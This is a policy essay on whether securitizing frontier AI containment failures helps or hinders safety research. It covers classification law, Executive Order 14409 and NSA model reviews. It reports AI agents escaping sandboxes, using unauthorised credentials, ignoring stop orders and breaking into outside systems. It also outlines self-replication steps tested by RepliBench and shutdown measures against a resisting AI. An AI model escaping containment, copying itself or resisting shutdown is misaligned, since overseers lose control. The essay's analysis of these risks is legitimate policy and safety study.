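# Would Securitizing Frontier AI Incidents Help or Hinder Safety Research?

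## What it means to treat an AI incident as a national security matter

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, test those models in restricted environments, usually called sandboxes. A sandbox is a set of computers with no internet connection, or with access to only a few approved services. Sometimes an AI system acts outside the environment or the limits its developer set for it, which is called a containment failure. For example, it might reach an outside server, use a password nobody gave it, or continue after an order to stop.

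The day after an AI incident, the developer has logs, a transcript of what the model did and perhaps a guess at the cause. Those details could help another company with a similar sandbox find the same hole, but they could also help a rival state or an attacker who wanted a model to break out. The developer can publish them, tell a few peers, tell a government agency or tell nobody, a decision OpenAI faced in July 2026. Once the government knows, it can treat the incident as a safety lesson to share or as a national security matter to restrict. Wrongly publishing a record is harder to undo than wrongly restricting it, because an agency can release a secret record later, though by then other developers may have repeated the failure.

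How much priority a government gives an AI incident and whether it keeps the findings secret are separate decisions, although people often conflate them. A government can assign its best engineers to an incident and still release what they find, or it can keep the findings secret while doing nothing about the incident.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

The wider process is called securitization, a term from international relations. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker with some authority declares that something valuable, traditionally the state, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker gains permission to take exceptional measures that normal rules and debate would not allow. The threat does not have to be real, because the portrayal only has to persuade the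 audience, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*.

In a containment failure, the speaker might be the head of an intelligence agency, the threatened object the country's computer networks, the audience Congress or the developer, and the exceptional measure an order not to publish. Outsiders can hardly tell a justified claim of a threat from an inflated one, because the evidence they would need is the first thing to become secret.

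Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used the theory to read 25 American "speech acts" about AI, including government reports, statements by scientific groups and press articles. They tagged passages with thirty codes and looked at how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They found two vocabularies in the government texts. Threat language is used to name an adversary and call for urgent defence, while risk language is used to describe conditions that could lead to harm and call for monitoring and regulation. In the scheme they adapted from earlier work on climate policy, threat language justifies exceptional measures, including secrecy, and risk language justifies precautions such as safety margins.

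The contrast is clearest in two official texts. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, 10.67% of the codings concerned militarization and 3.34% concerned regulation. The report also contained 696 references to China. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.60% of the codings concerned militarization and 20.32% concerned regulation.

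That is thin evidence about the consequences of threat language. A commission with a national security mandate will naturally write about the military, and the paper attributes much of the difference to mandate. It also coded only words and did not track what any agency went on to publish or withhold, so the link from threat language to secrecy rests on the theory, not the data. The distinction is still useful for incidents, because the same event can be described in either vocabulary. Calling it a capability that a foreign power could steal leads naturally to limiting who can read about it, while calling it a flaw in a common type of sandbox leads naturally to finding everyone who uses that type.

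Much of the scientific writing in the sample treats humanity, not the United States, as the thing in danger. Scholars call this macrosecuritization. It changes who counts as an insider, because a danger to everyone is a reason to warn foreign laboratories. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a national framing does not always work against the wider interest. If Washington made AI companies guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against Chinese theft, terrorists would also find the weights harder to get. They worry about states that care more about beating a rival than about the shared danger, and on the whole they prefer to handle AI through ordinary regulation.

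### From a confidential notice to a born-secret rule

"Treating it as a security matter" can mean anything from a phone call to a criminal statute. The table runs from mild to severe.

| Measure | What happens | Who may still read the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential notice to a civilian agency | The developer reports to a regulator or a public safety institute | The developer and the agency's staff, and everyone else if the developer chooses to publish |
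| Notice to a security agency | The report goes to an intelligence, defence or cyber agency | The developer and the officials concerned; the developer may still publish its own account |
| Requested halt | An agency asks the developer to stop a line of work | The same people, but the experiments that would have explained the failure may never take place |
| Prepublication review | An author submits a paper to an agency before it appears, by law or by agreement | The reviewers first, then the public, minus whatever comes out in review |
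| Export control | The law forbids sending technical details abroad or to foreign nationals without a licence | Domestic readers, and foreigners who hold a licence |
| Classification | An official marks the information as secret | People with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know |
| Born-secret rule | A statute makes a whole category secret from the moment anyone creates it | Only people whom the government authorizes; even the discoverer may not pass it on |

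The mild measures can be adopted without an emergency and barely count as securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that drug makers and airlines are already subject to mandatory reporting of this sort. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 makes a comparable request of AI developers, asking them to voluntarily provide access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

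Classification reduces access most sharply for outside researchers, who study AI safety without working for the developer involved or for a security agency. Even a researcher with a clearance must also have a "need to know," which the rules define as a determination by the executive branch that she requires the information to perform or assist in an authorized governmental function. An academic who wants to check the developer's explanation for a sandbox escape has no such function unless an agency gives her one. Export controls harm research less visibly. AI research groups are international, and a paper on a public website reaches foreign readers at once, so a rule against sharing information with foreigners can in practice restrict publication.

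### Which laws reach a company's own records

A developer's logs belong to the developer, and the ordinary US classification system covers the government's own information. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows information to be classified only if the US government owns it, produced it, had it produced, or controls it. The information must also fall into a listed category, and the classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. The level is "Confidential" if disclosure could cause damage, "Secret" if the damage could be serious, and "Top Secret" if it could be exceptionally grave.

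AI incidents would usually fit the subject categories for classification, which include cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. The obstacle is ownership. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the policy's aim as protecting "government-held information", and the government does not initially hold the transcript of a model misbehaving on a private company's servers.

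A contract can make a developer's information about an incident subject to classification rules. A contractor, licensee or grantee who produces information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An agency that receives a developer's report may also classify its own analysis of that report. If the agency shares the analysis with the developer, anyone who summarizes it must copy the classification markings, so the company's next internal memo on its own accident may be partly classified.

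The order also forbids several of the abuses people fear from security handling. Officials may not classify information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare anyone embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security, or any information when there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. These rules are good, but outsiders have little power to enforce them. People who already have lawful access may challenge a marking and are protected against retribution, but the order itself gives nobody else a right to sue. Outsiders may request a declassification review and appeal a refusal to an interagency panel, but this helps only if they know there is something to request.

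Unless an official sets an earlier date, information stays classified for 10 years by default, and it can stay classified for up to 25. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was published less than 10 years ago, so a safety finding released after that long would be of only historical interest.

Three bodies of law reach private information more directly. The first, the Invention Secrecy Act, applies even where the government has no property interest in an invention. The patent office shows potentially sensitive applications to the defence agencies, and if an agency judges that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order the invention kept secret. An order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and may claim compensation. An inventor who discloses anyway can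 lose the patent claim and all claims against the government. The process starts with a patent application, so the Act could cover a new containment technique that a company tried to patent, but not an incident report.

Export law has no such trigger. The Arms Export Control Act lets the President put items on a Munitions List and require a licence to export them. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that the list covered encryption software, and that a researcher named Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own. The government could similarly restrict the technical core of an incident report, such as the working code a model used to escape.

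The Atomic Energy Act goes furthest. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the 1946 act and its 1954 successor were the only US statutes at the time of his writing that had set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. The 1946 act created the category of Restricted Data, which the 1954 act kept and defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (essentially the fuel for bombs and reactors) and the use of that material in producing energy. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that an ordinary secret is "born in the open" and an official must then act to close it, while nuclear information is secret from its creation, whoever creates it. Their example is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public sources and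 had his work classified by the government. Congress was uneasy enough about this kind of power that in December 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations adopted a report called *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*.

Zhang and Henderson think that parts of an AI model might be "born secret," meaning classified from the moment they exist. If a model's output explained how to build a nuclear weapon, the output could count as Restricted Data even if the model had pieced it together from public texts. Perhaps only the outputs of a closed model would qualify, since its developer can filter them, but the weights of an open model, which anyone can download, might themselves qualify as soon as training put the information there. The government could subpoena the developer and could ask a court to block a release.

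None of this covers a typical containment failure. A model that escapes a sandbox and reads someone's email has disclosed nothing about atomic weapons. The act would apply in a narrower case, where the model was being tested on its nuclear knowledge at the time and the transcript contained the answers. Congress would have to pass a new law to make containment failures themselves born secret. Mark and Scher, who consider classifying dangerous AI research sound policy, cite the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent for such a law.

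### The *Progressive* case and the limit on restraining publication

Any such law would raise First Amendment questions. American courts have directly considered a born-secret rule only once, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), before Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The magazine argued that anyone who searched diligently could find the data. The government replied that some of it was new, and that public facts could become dangerous when combined. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the manuscript.

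Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But it could help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends. He based his decision on the "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, which a later court could correct, while wrongly ruling against the government might end in nuclear war. Warren ruled for the government on March 28, 1979, and believed the injunction would be the first of its kind in the country's history.

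Judge Warren also had to distinguish his case from the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court had refused eight years earlier to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. He said that the history covered events three to twenty years old, that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and that in his case a specific statute forbade the disclosure.

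The material stayed secret for about half a year, until another newspaper printed much of it and the government gave up the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1, and the magazine ran the article in November, according to MTSU's reference article *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Because no higher court reviewed the reasoning, the ruling binds nobody else.

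Warren could find no reason why the public needed technical details of bomb construction to debate nuclear policy. After an AI containment failure, however, other developers need the technical details to look for the same flaw in their own systems. Warren's argument from disparity of risk carries over to AI incidents more easily, perhaps too easily. It supports censorship whenever the imagined catastrophe is large enough, and it rests on the assumption that withholding information is the safer mistake. If five other companies' sandboxes have the flaw described in a secret report, secrecy could also lead to a catastrophe. In a brief that Warren admired, the Federation of American Scientists predicted that the conflict would recur over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, and urged the two sides to settle it out of court.

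Mark and Scher expect a court to be harder to convince about AI than Warren was about the hydrogen bomb. Enforcing classification against someone who wanted to publish AI research would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. The government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and citing national security is not enough. In September 2025 Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. Government lawyers could now cite the containment failures of 2026, but if an incident did little harm, they would struggle to show that describing it would do irreparable harm.

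This limit protects people who have information and want to share it, but it doesn't help a researcher who never sees the logs. A developer can keep an incident secret without a court order, either because it prefers to or because it has signed a contract promising to. Mild, voluntary measures may therefore have more effect than dramatic ones.

### Safety learning and the two questions

To judge any of these measures one needs to know what they might help or damage. Safety learning is the process by which people find the causes of a failure, check them, pass them on and act on them. It has four steps:

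1. Detect: somebody notices that the system acted outside its limits, and records it.
2. Explain: somebody works out why, in enough detail that a person with no stake in the answer could check it.
3. Share: the explanation reaches those who run or study similar systems, with enough detail for them to look for the same fault.
4. Change practice: they alter the training, the sandbox or the monitoring, and test whether the alteration works.

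A measure can help at one step and hurt at another. A security agency may have forensic tools and intelligence that no AI company has, which would help with detection, but it may then classify its findings, which would prevent them from being shared. A promise of confidentiality may bring in reports that staff would otherwise bury, but fewer people would be able to read them. Even when a record is entirely public, readers may learn nothing from it if the developer discloses that an incident happened but not why.

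Whether securitizing incidents would help or hinder safety research therefore depends on whether security handling improves control of the systems, so that fewer of them escape or do harm if they escape, and on whether it suppresses disclosure and outside research. It could do both. The answer would then depend on whether a government can improve control without suppressing disclosure and research, and on how much the lost research would have improved control.

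## How governments already treat frontier AI as a security matter

In 2026 the US government asked an intelligence agency to judge new AI models, barred foreigners from using one of them, and reportedly got three companies to halt a line of research. Most of these actions had little to do with containment failures, but they give some idea of how the government would handle one. Some of this information comes from official documents and signed statements. The rest comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some of what they said may turn out to be wrong.

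### Executive Order 14409

By the time President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, AI models had become very good at finding security flaws in software. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used programs, and that Anthropic had delayed its release so that 150 "key players" in cyber defence could start patching. An earlier draft of the order asked developers for 90 days of early access to such models. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The final version asks for up to 30 days.

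Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments and agencies 60 days to set up a review of advanced models. They included the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government. The review begins with a "classified benchmarking process", which secretly tests a model's cyber capabilities. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement.

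These tests measure what a model can do, not how it behaves. A model that can break into networks on request could cross the threshold even if it always obeys its operator. A less capable model that keeps ignoring orders to stop would fall below it. Capability and behaviour overlap, since a model needs some hacking skill to get out of a well-built sandbox, but a cyber benchmark would miss many faults that safety researchers look for.

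Developers may then take part in a voluntary framework, which has three steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

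The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The order does not specify who must follow them, so it is unclear whether a developer could publish what the government's testers found.

Section 3 mentions outside researchers only once, in directing the agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and it gives no criteria for what is appropriate. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a researcher whom the NSA turned away could not use it to sue. Developers are not much better off. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that they can decline the program but not the label.

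The order includes no request or requirement that developers report containment failures. It creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can share information about software vulnerabilities, check them and distribute patches. This resembles the safety learning described earlier, but the clearinghouse covers flaws that AI finds in other people's software, and the order creates no equivalent for incidents in which the AI itself misbehaves.

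Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. The president gave up little by this because, as a commentary in the online law journal Just Security pointed out, the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without invoking an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as voluntary national security oversight and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also describes a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattacks.

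### A framework that few people have read

The agencies had until August 1 to write the framework, and a White House official said they finished on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government has classified the benchmarks and the thresholds. The framework itself is unclassified, as Constantin (2026) noted in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, but the White House has not published it. Because the framework is unclassified, the rules that restrain classification, including the ban on hiding administrative errors and the default limit of 10 years, do not apply to it, even though it remains secret.

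On August 4, officials went through the framework's text with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Most of what is known about that day comes from unnamed sources. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand. They presumably meant the final version, since three of the four companies had commented on a draft. Three sources said the White House did not plan to release the framework and would give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Even those companies may not have a copy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let people at the meeting scan or photograph the document, so the companies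 are largely relying on memory. The White House did not reply when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Several people briefed on the meetings told Axios, in its August report *Scoop* (2026), that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios also found that it leaves out open models and has no process for reporting incidents to the public. That gap became obvious after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On August 4, hours after the companies left the White House, OpenAI reported two more security breaches.

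Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, and then sued. In September the government released 132 pages. The group shared them with the AI critic Gary Marcus, whose *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) describes page after page of grey redaction boxes. He learned little except that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the correspondence. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead counsel on the case, said the group would continue the lawsuit and expected to agree soon on a schedule for further releases.

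The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether participating developers could still share their models with foreign governments. Critics from the free-market R Street Institute to the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, call the arrangement licensing in practice.

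### Restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The administration also acted outside the voluntary framework. In the second week of June, days after Trump signed the order, the federal government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". In July, the Congressional Research Service wrote, apparently about the same episode, that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It contrasted this requirement with the order's voluntary approach and suggested that Congress consider how the two fit together.

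The legal basis was export control. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, called a "deemed export", even if it happens within the United States. The rule fits AI models awkwardly, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. A foreigner with a Fable 5 account has only "potential access" to answers the model has not yet written, and the department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release of technology. The department could in principle have put the model on its list of controlled items instead, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

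The ban covered the use of a model, not information about an incident. It would still affect safety research, because foreign academics cannot look for faults in a model they are not allowed to use, and they cannot easily repeat their American colleagues' published experiments.

Two weeks later the administration got a similar result without a formal ban. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed leaks that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the federal government. Less than four weeks earlier, the order had promised that licensing would not be mandatory.

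### The pause on AI code-breaking research

The government went further in handling AI research on code-breaking. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve without a key. If somebody finds a shortcut for one of these problems, every system that relies on it becomes weaker at once, including systems that hold years of stored messages.

AI companies found such weaknesses and told the government before they told the public. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them. VandeHei (2026) gave a fuller account, based on private conversations, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He reported that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google)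 had been talking to the administration since the summer. They told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian testing body in the Commerce Department, that they were making progress on the relevant mathematics much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

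The NSA then asked the companies to pause their cryptography research, according to unnamed sources in several news reports. *The New York Times* reported on December 3 that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier, and had also asked them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this by the next day, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). A December 6 Reuters story, reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), reported that the agency had asked Google too. Its two sources said that Google's cryptography research had stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

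The government first informed the public on December 2, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the faster move the same day, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

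The warning did not identify the weakened systems. The NSA's guidance listed several encryption methods to find and remove, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but did not indicate whether anyone had broken them. Days earlier, Anthropic had published research on attacking lattice cryptography, a family of methods that includes some of the new post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether the government's warning referred to that research. The joint statement of December 5 clarified that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice research and did not affect the post-quantum standards.

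In that statement, the two companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention a pause, but they cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who had written in *Fortune* the day before that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure, which is consistent with withholding the methods, but her objection to slowing research applies to the pause the companies had reportedly accepted.

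OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more comfortable with the government's role. On a podcast that aired on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". He described encryption as a special case because of the government's strong interest in it, so his remarks do not show that he would accept the same treatment for a sandbox escape.

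Two reports that day suggested that the government's involvement went well beyond one pause. VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of it. He did not identify the models, his sources or the grounds for rejection, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA was worried about hacking skill, bad behaviour or something else. If he is right, the government has in practice been doing something close to the preclearance that its own order disclaims.

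Reuters reported that the NSA was considering permanent rules for AI-powered cryptography research. Its sources described three:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.
- Companies would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

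The agency had shared its proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance rule would be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the government's failed attempt to control encryption in the 1990s. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might have their work classified and lose the right to read it. Another said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters he expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the same research freely.

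All of this concerned a hazardous discovery. By the companies' account, researchers were testing their models' cryptographic abilities and found real weaknesses. Nobody has suggested that a model left its sandbox or disobeyed anyone. The harm would come from other people learning the result, so the case for secrecy is much stronger than for most escapes.

The government's warning was also useful without the details, because an engineer can replace an old encryption method with a post-quantum one without knowing what is wrong with the old one. A warning about a containment failure would rarely be useful without details.

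The episode is better evidence about how the government and the companies behave. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily reported to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". If the anonymous accounts are right, the NSA then stopped research at three of the world's leading AI companies with a request, without a court order or a new law. A company that had just had an embarrassing escape might agree to such a request even more readily, since silence would also protect its reputation.

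Anthropic did publish its lattice results for others to scrutinize, after first showing them to a group of outside cryptographers and to the government. This is a form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a weakness first tells those who can fix it and tells the public later. The published results were theoretical and had no practical consequences for today's systems. Within a few weeks of publishing them, the company also withheld findings about cryptography that now protects the internet. An agency or a company could sort incident reports in the same way, by how much the details would help an attacker.

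### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, telling it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. The institute works with the defence laboratory and the intelligence agencies, and companies give it access to models before release. But it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and publishing research is a large part of its work.

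Some of that research bears directly on containment. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself and keep running without permission. Its researchers divided the task into obtaining money and computers, stealing the model's own weights, installing a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. They found that the models of the time could do many of these parts but could not credibly complete the whole task. A spy agency might well have classified such a study, but because the institute published it, other researchers could criticize the tests and build on them. The institute has also made Inspect, the software it uses to run its evaluations, free for anyone to use.

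The institute does withhold some information. When it published early test results in May 2024, it replaced the models' names with colours. It also has no legal power to demand a model or an incident log, so it depends on companies cooperating voluntarily, and they could stop if it embarrassed them. It has never had to break codes or spy on foreign governments, jobs that Britain leaves to GCHQ, its counterpart to the NSA.

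The United States has its own civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the British institute, and they published a joint report in November 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, so publication was voluntary. Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the power to designate covered models and gave the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a consulting role.

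## The case for national security handling

In May 2026, before Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the power to designate covered models, officials still disagreed about who should test them. The White House had proposed putting an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, and the Commerce Department was resisting. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted Commerce to have a role too. But he told a conference that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

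Himes was talking about what models can do. Supporters of security handling have written much less about the records of containment failures, so we have to infer part of their case from arguments about theft, hacking and emergencies. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht fears that secrecy will concentrate power in the intelligence agencies, yet he calls the case for securitization "too good on the substance" to attack head-on. The case consists of five arguments, some for secrecy and some only for giving incidents a higher priority.

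### A full account may show an adversary what to copy

Suppose a model escapes its sandbox through an unknown flaw in widely used software. A complete report would describe the flaw, the commands the model ran, and the tools and instructions that helped it succeed. An attacker could run the same commands against anyone who had not yet fixed the flaw, and a rival laboratory might learn how to get the same hacking performance from its own model.

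Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, thinks AI companies resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary businesses. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) wants the riskiest models kept in government-audited data centres and run by vetted staff, under a classification system that treats both the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. He cites a report by the company Gladstone AI describing ways to paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were training their own models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, on an "industrial scale".

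This evidence is limited to the theft of weights, designs and huge numbers of answers. An incident report can leave out the weights and the design, and one transcript would add little to a distillation campaign. Arnold himself would require transparency and safety evaluations for models of intermediate risk, and keep secret only especially sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms.

Defenders of national security handling can reply that nobody can be sure in advance which detail an adversary lacks, and that publication is hard to undo. These are good reasons to have someone check a report before publication and remove working attack code. They are weaker reasons to withhold the explanation of the failure, which other developers need, although how much attackers learn from such explanations is an empirical question.

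### Only security agencies combine skill, secure facilities and legal reach

VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack-test the best models and deal with a sudden encryption crisis. On a web page titled *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the NSA likewise claims "deep technical expertise and extensive threat insights". The threat insights are more distinctive, because an intelligence agency knows things about foreign hackers that no university or AI company can lawfully collect. That knowledge could help investigators determine whether a model that suddenly contacts an outside server is acting on its own or following an intruder's instructions.

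In August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos, partly to test the defences of US military networks.

Critics can dispute all three parts of the argument. Knowing how to break into a network is different from knowing why a model ignored an order to stop, and Semafor argues that the private sector has studied AI safety far more than the government has. Leicht worries about an "underequipped and overconfident" intelligence agency taking over work that outside evaluators now do. According to Defense One (2026), Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A classified network may be a poor place to keep the transcript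 of a model's escape if the next model can read it. The NSA also has less legal authority than it appears to. Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 off the market belong to the Commerce Department.

The defenders' best answer is that everyone else has the same weaknesses or worse ones. Civilian networks are hardly safer, and the NSA can borrow engineers from the companies. But a civilian agency can also borrow staff from the NSA. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversees a rapid-response group called TRAINS, which draws on the NSA, the Defense and Energy Departments and the National Institutes of Health. So the government has good reason to involve the NSA in a serious investigation, but it does not have to put the agency in charge.

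### A fast loss of control needs an emergency response

A journal takes months to review a paper, but officials would have hours or days to decide what to shut down if copies of a model were spreading across the internet. This situation is usually called *loss of control*, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

The research organization RAND rehearsed such a crisis four times in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercises, in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide, and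 were taking over factories.

The players kept asking who was responsible because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation around Taiwan. If an AI had, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They also wanted a way to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, and a plan written before the crisis, which they thought the United States lacked.

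RAND wrote the scenario for these exercises, so they show what people in such a meeting would ask for, not what would work. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second round. They also pointed out that most AI talent works at private companies, so the government would probably need those companies to analyse the rogue agents.

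Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidents from cases in which an AI deliberately resists. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Against a resisting AI, he recommends escalating from isolating particular machines, to shutting down networks and data centres, to cutting electricity despite catastrophic side effects. Officials would then have to remove the threat before restoring service, because the system might have left dormant copies on other devices. Because no safety institute could order a blackout, Gruetzemacher thinks the escalating measures need authorization at the national security level.

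The idea is spreading among governments and researchers. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) made loss of control one of its three scenarios for the US government. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

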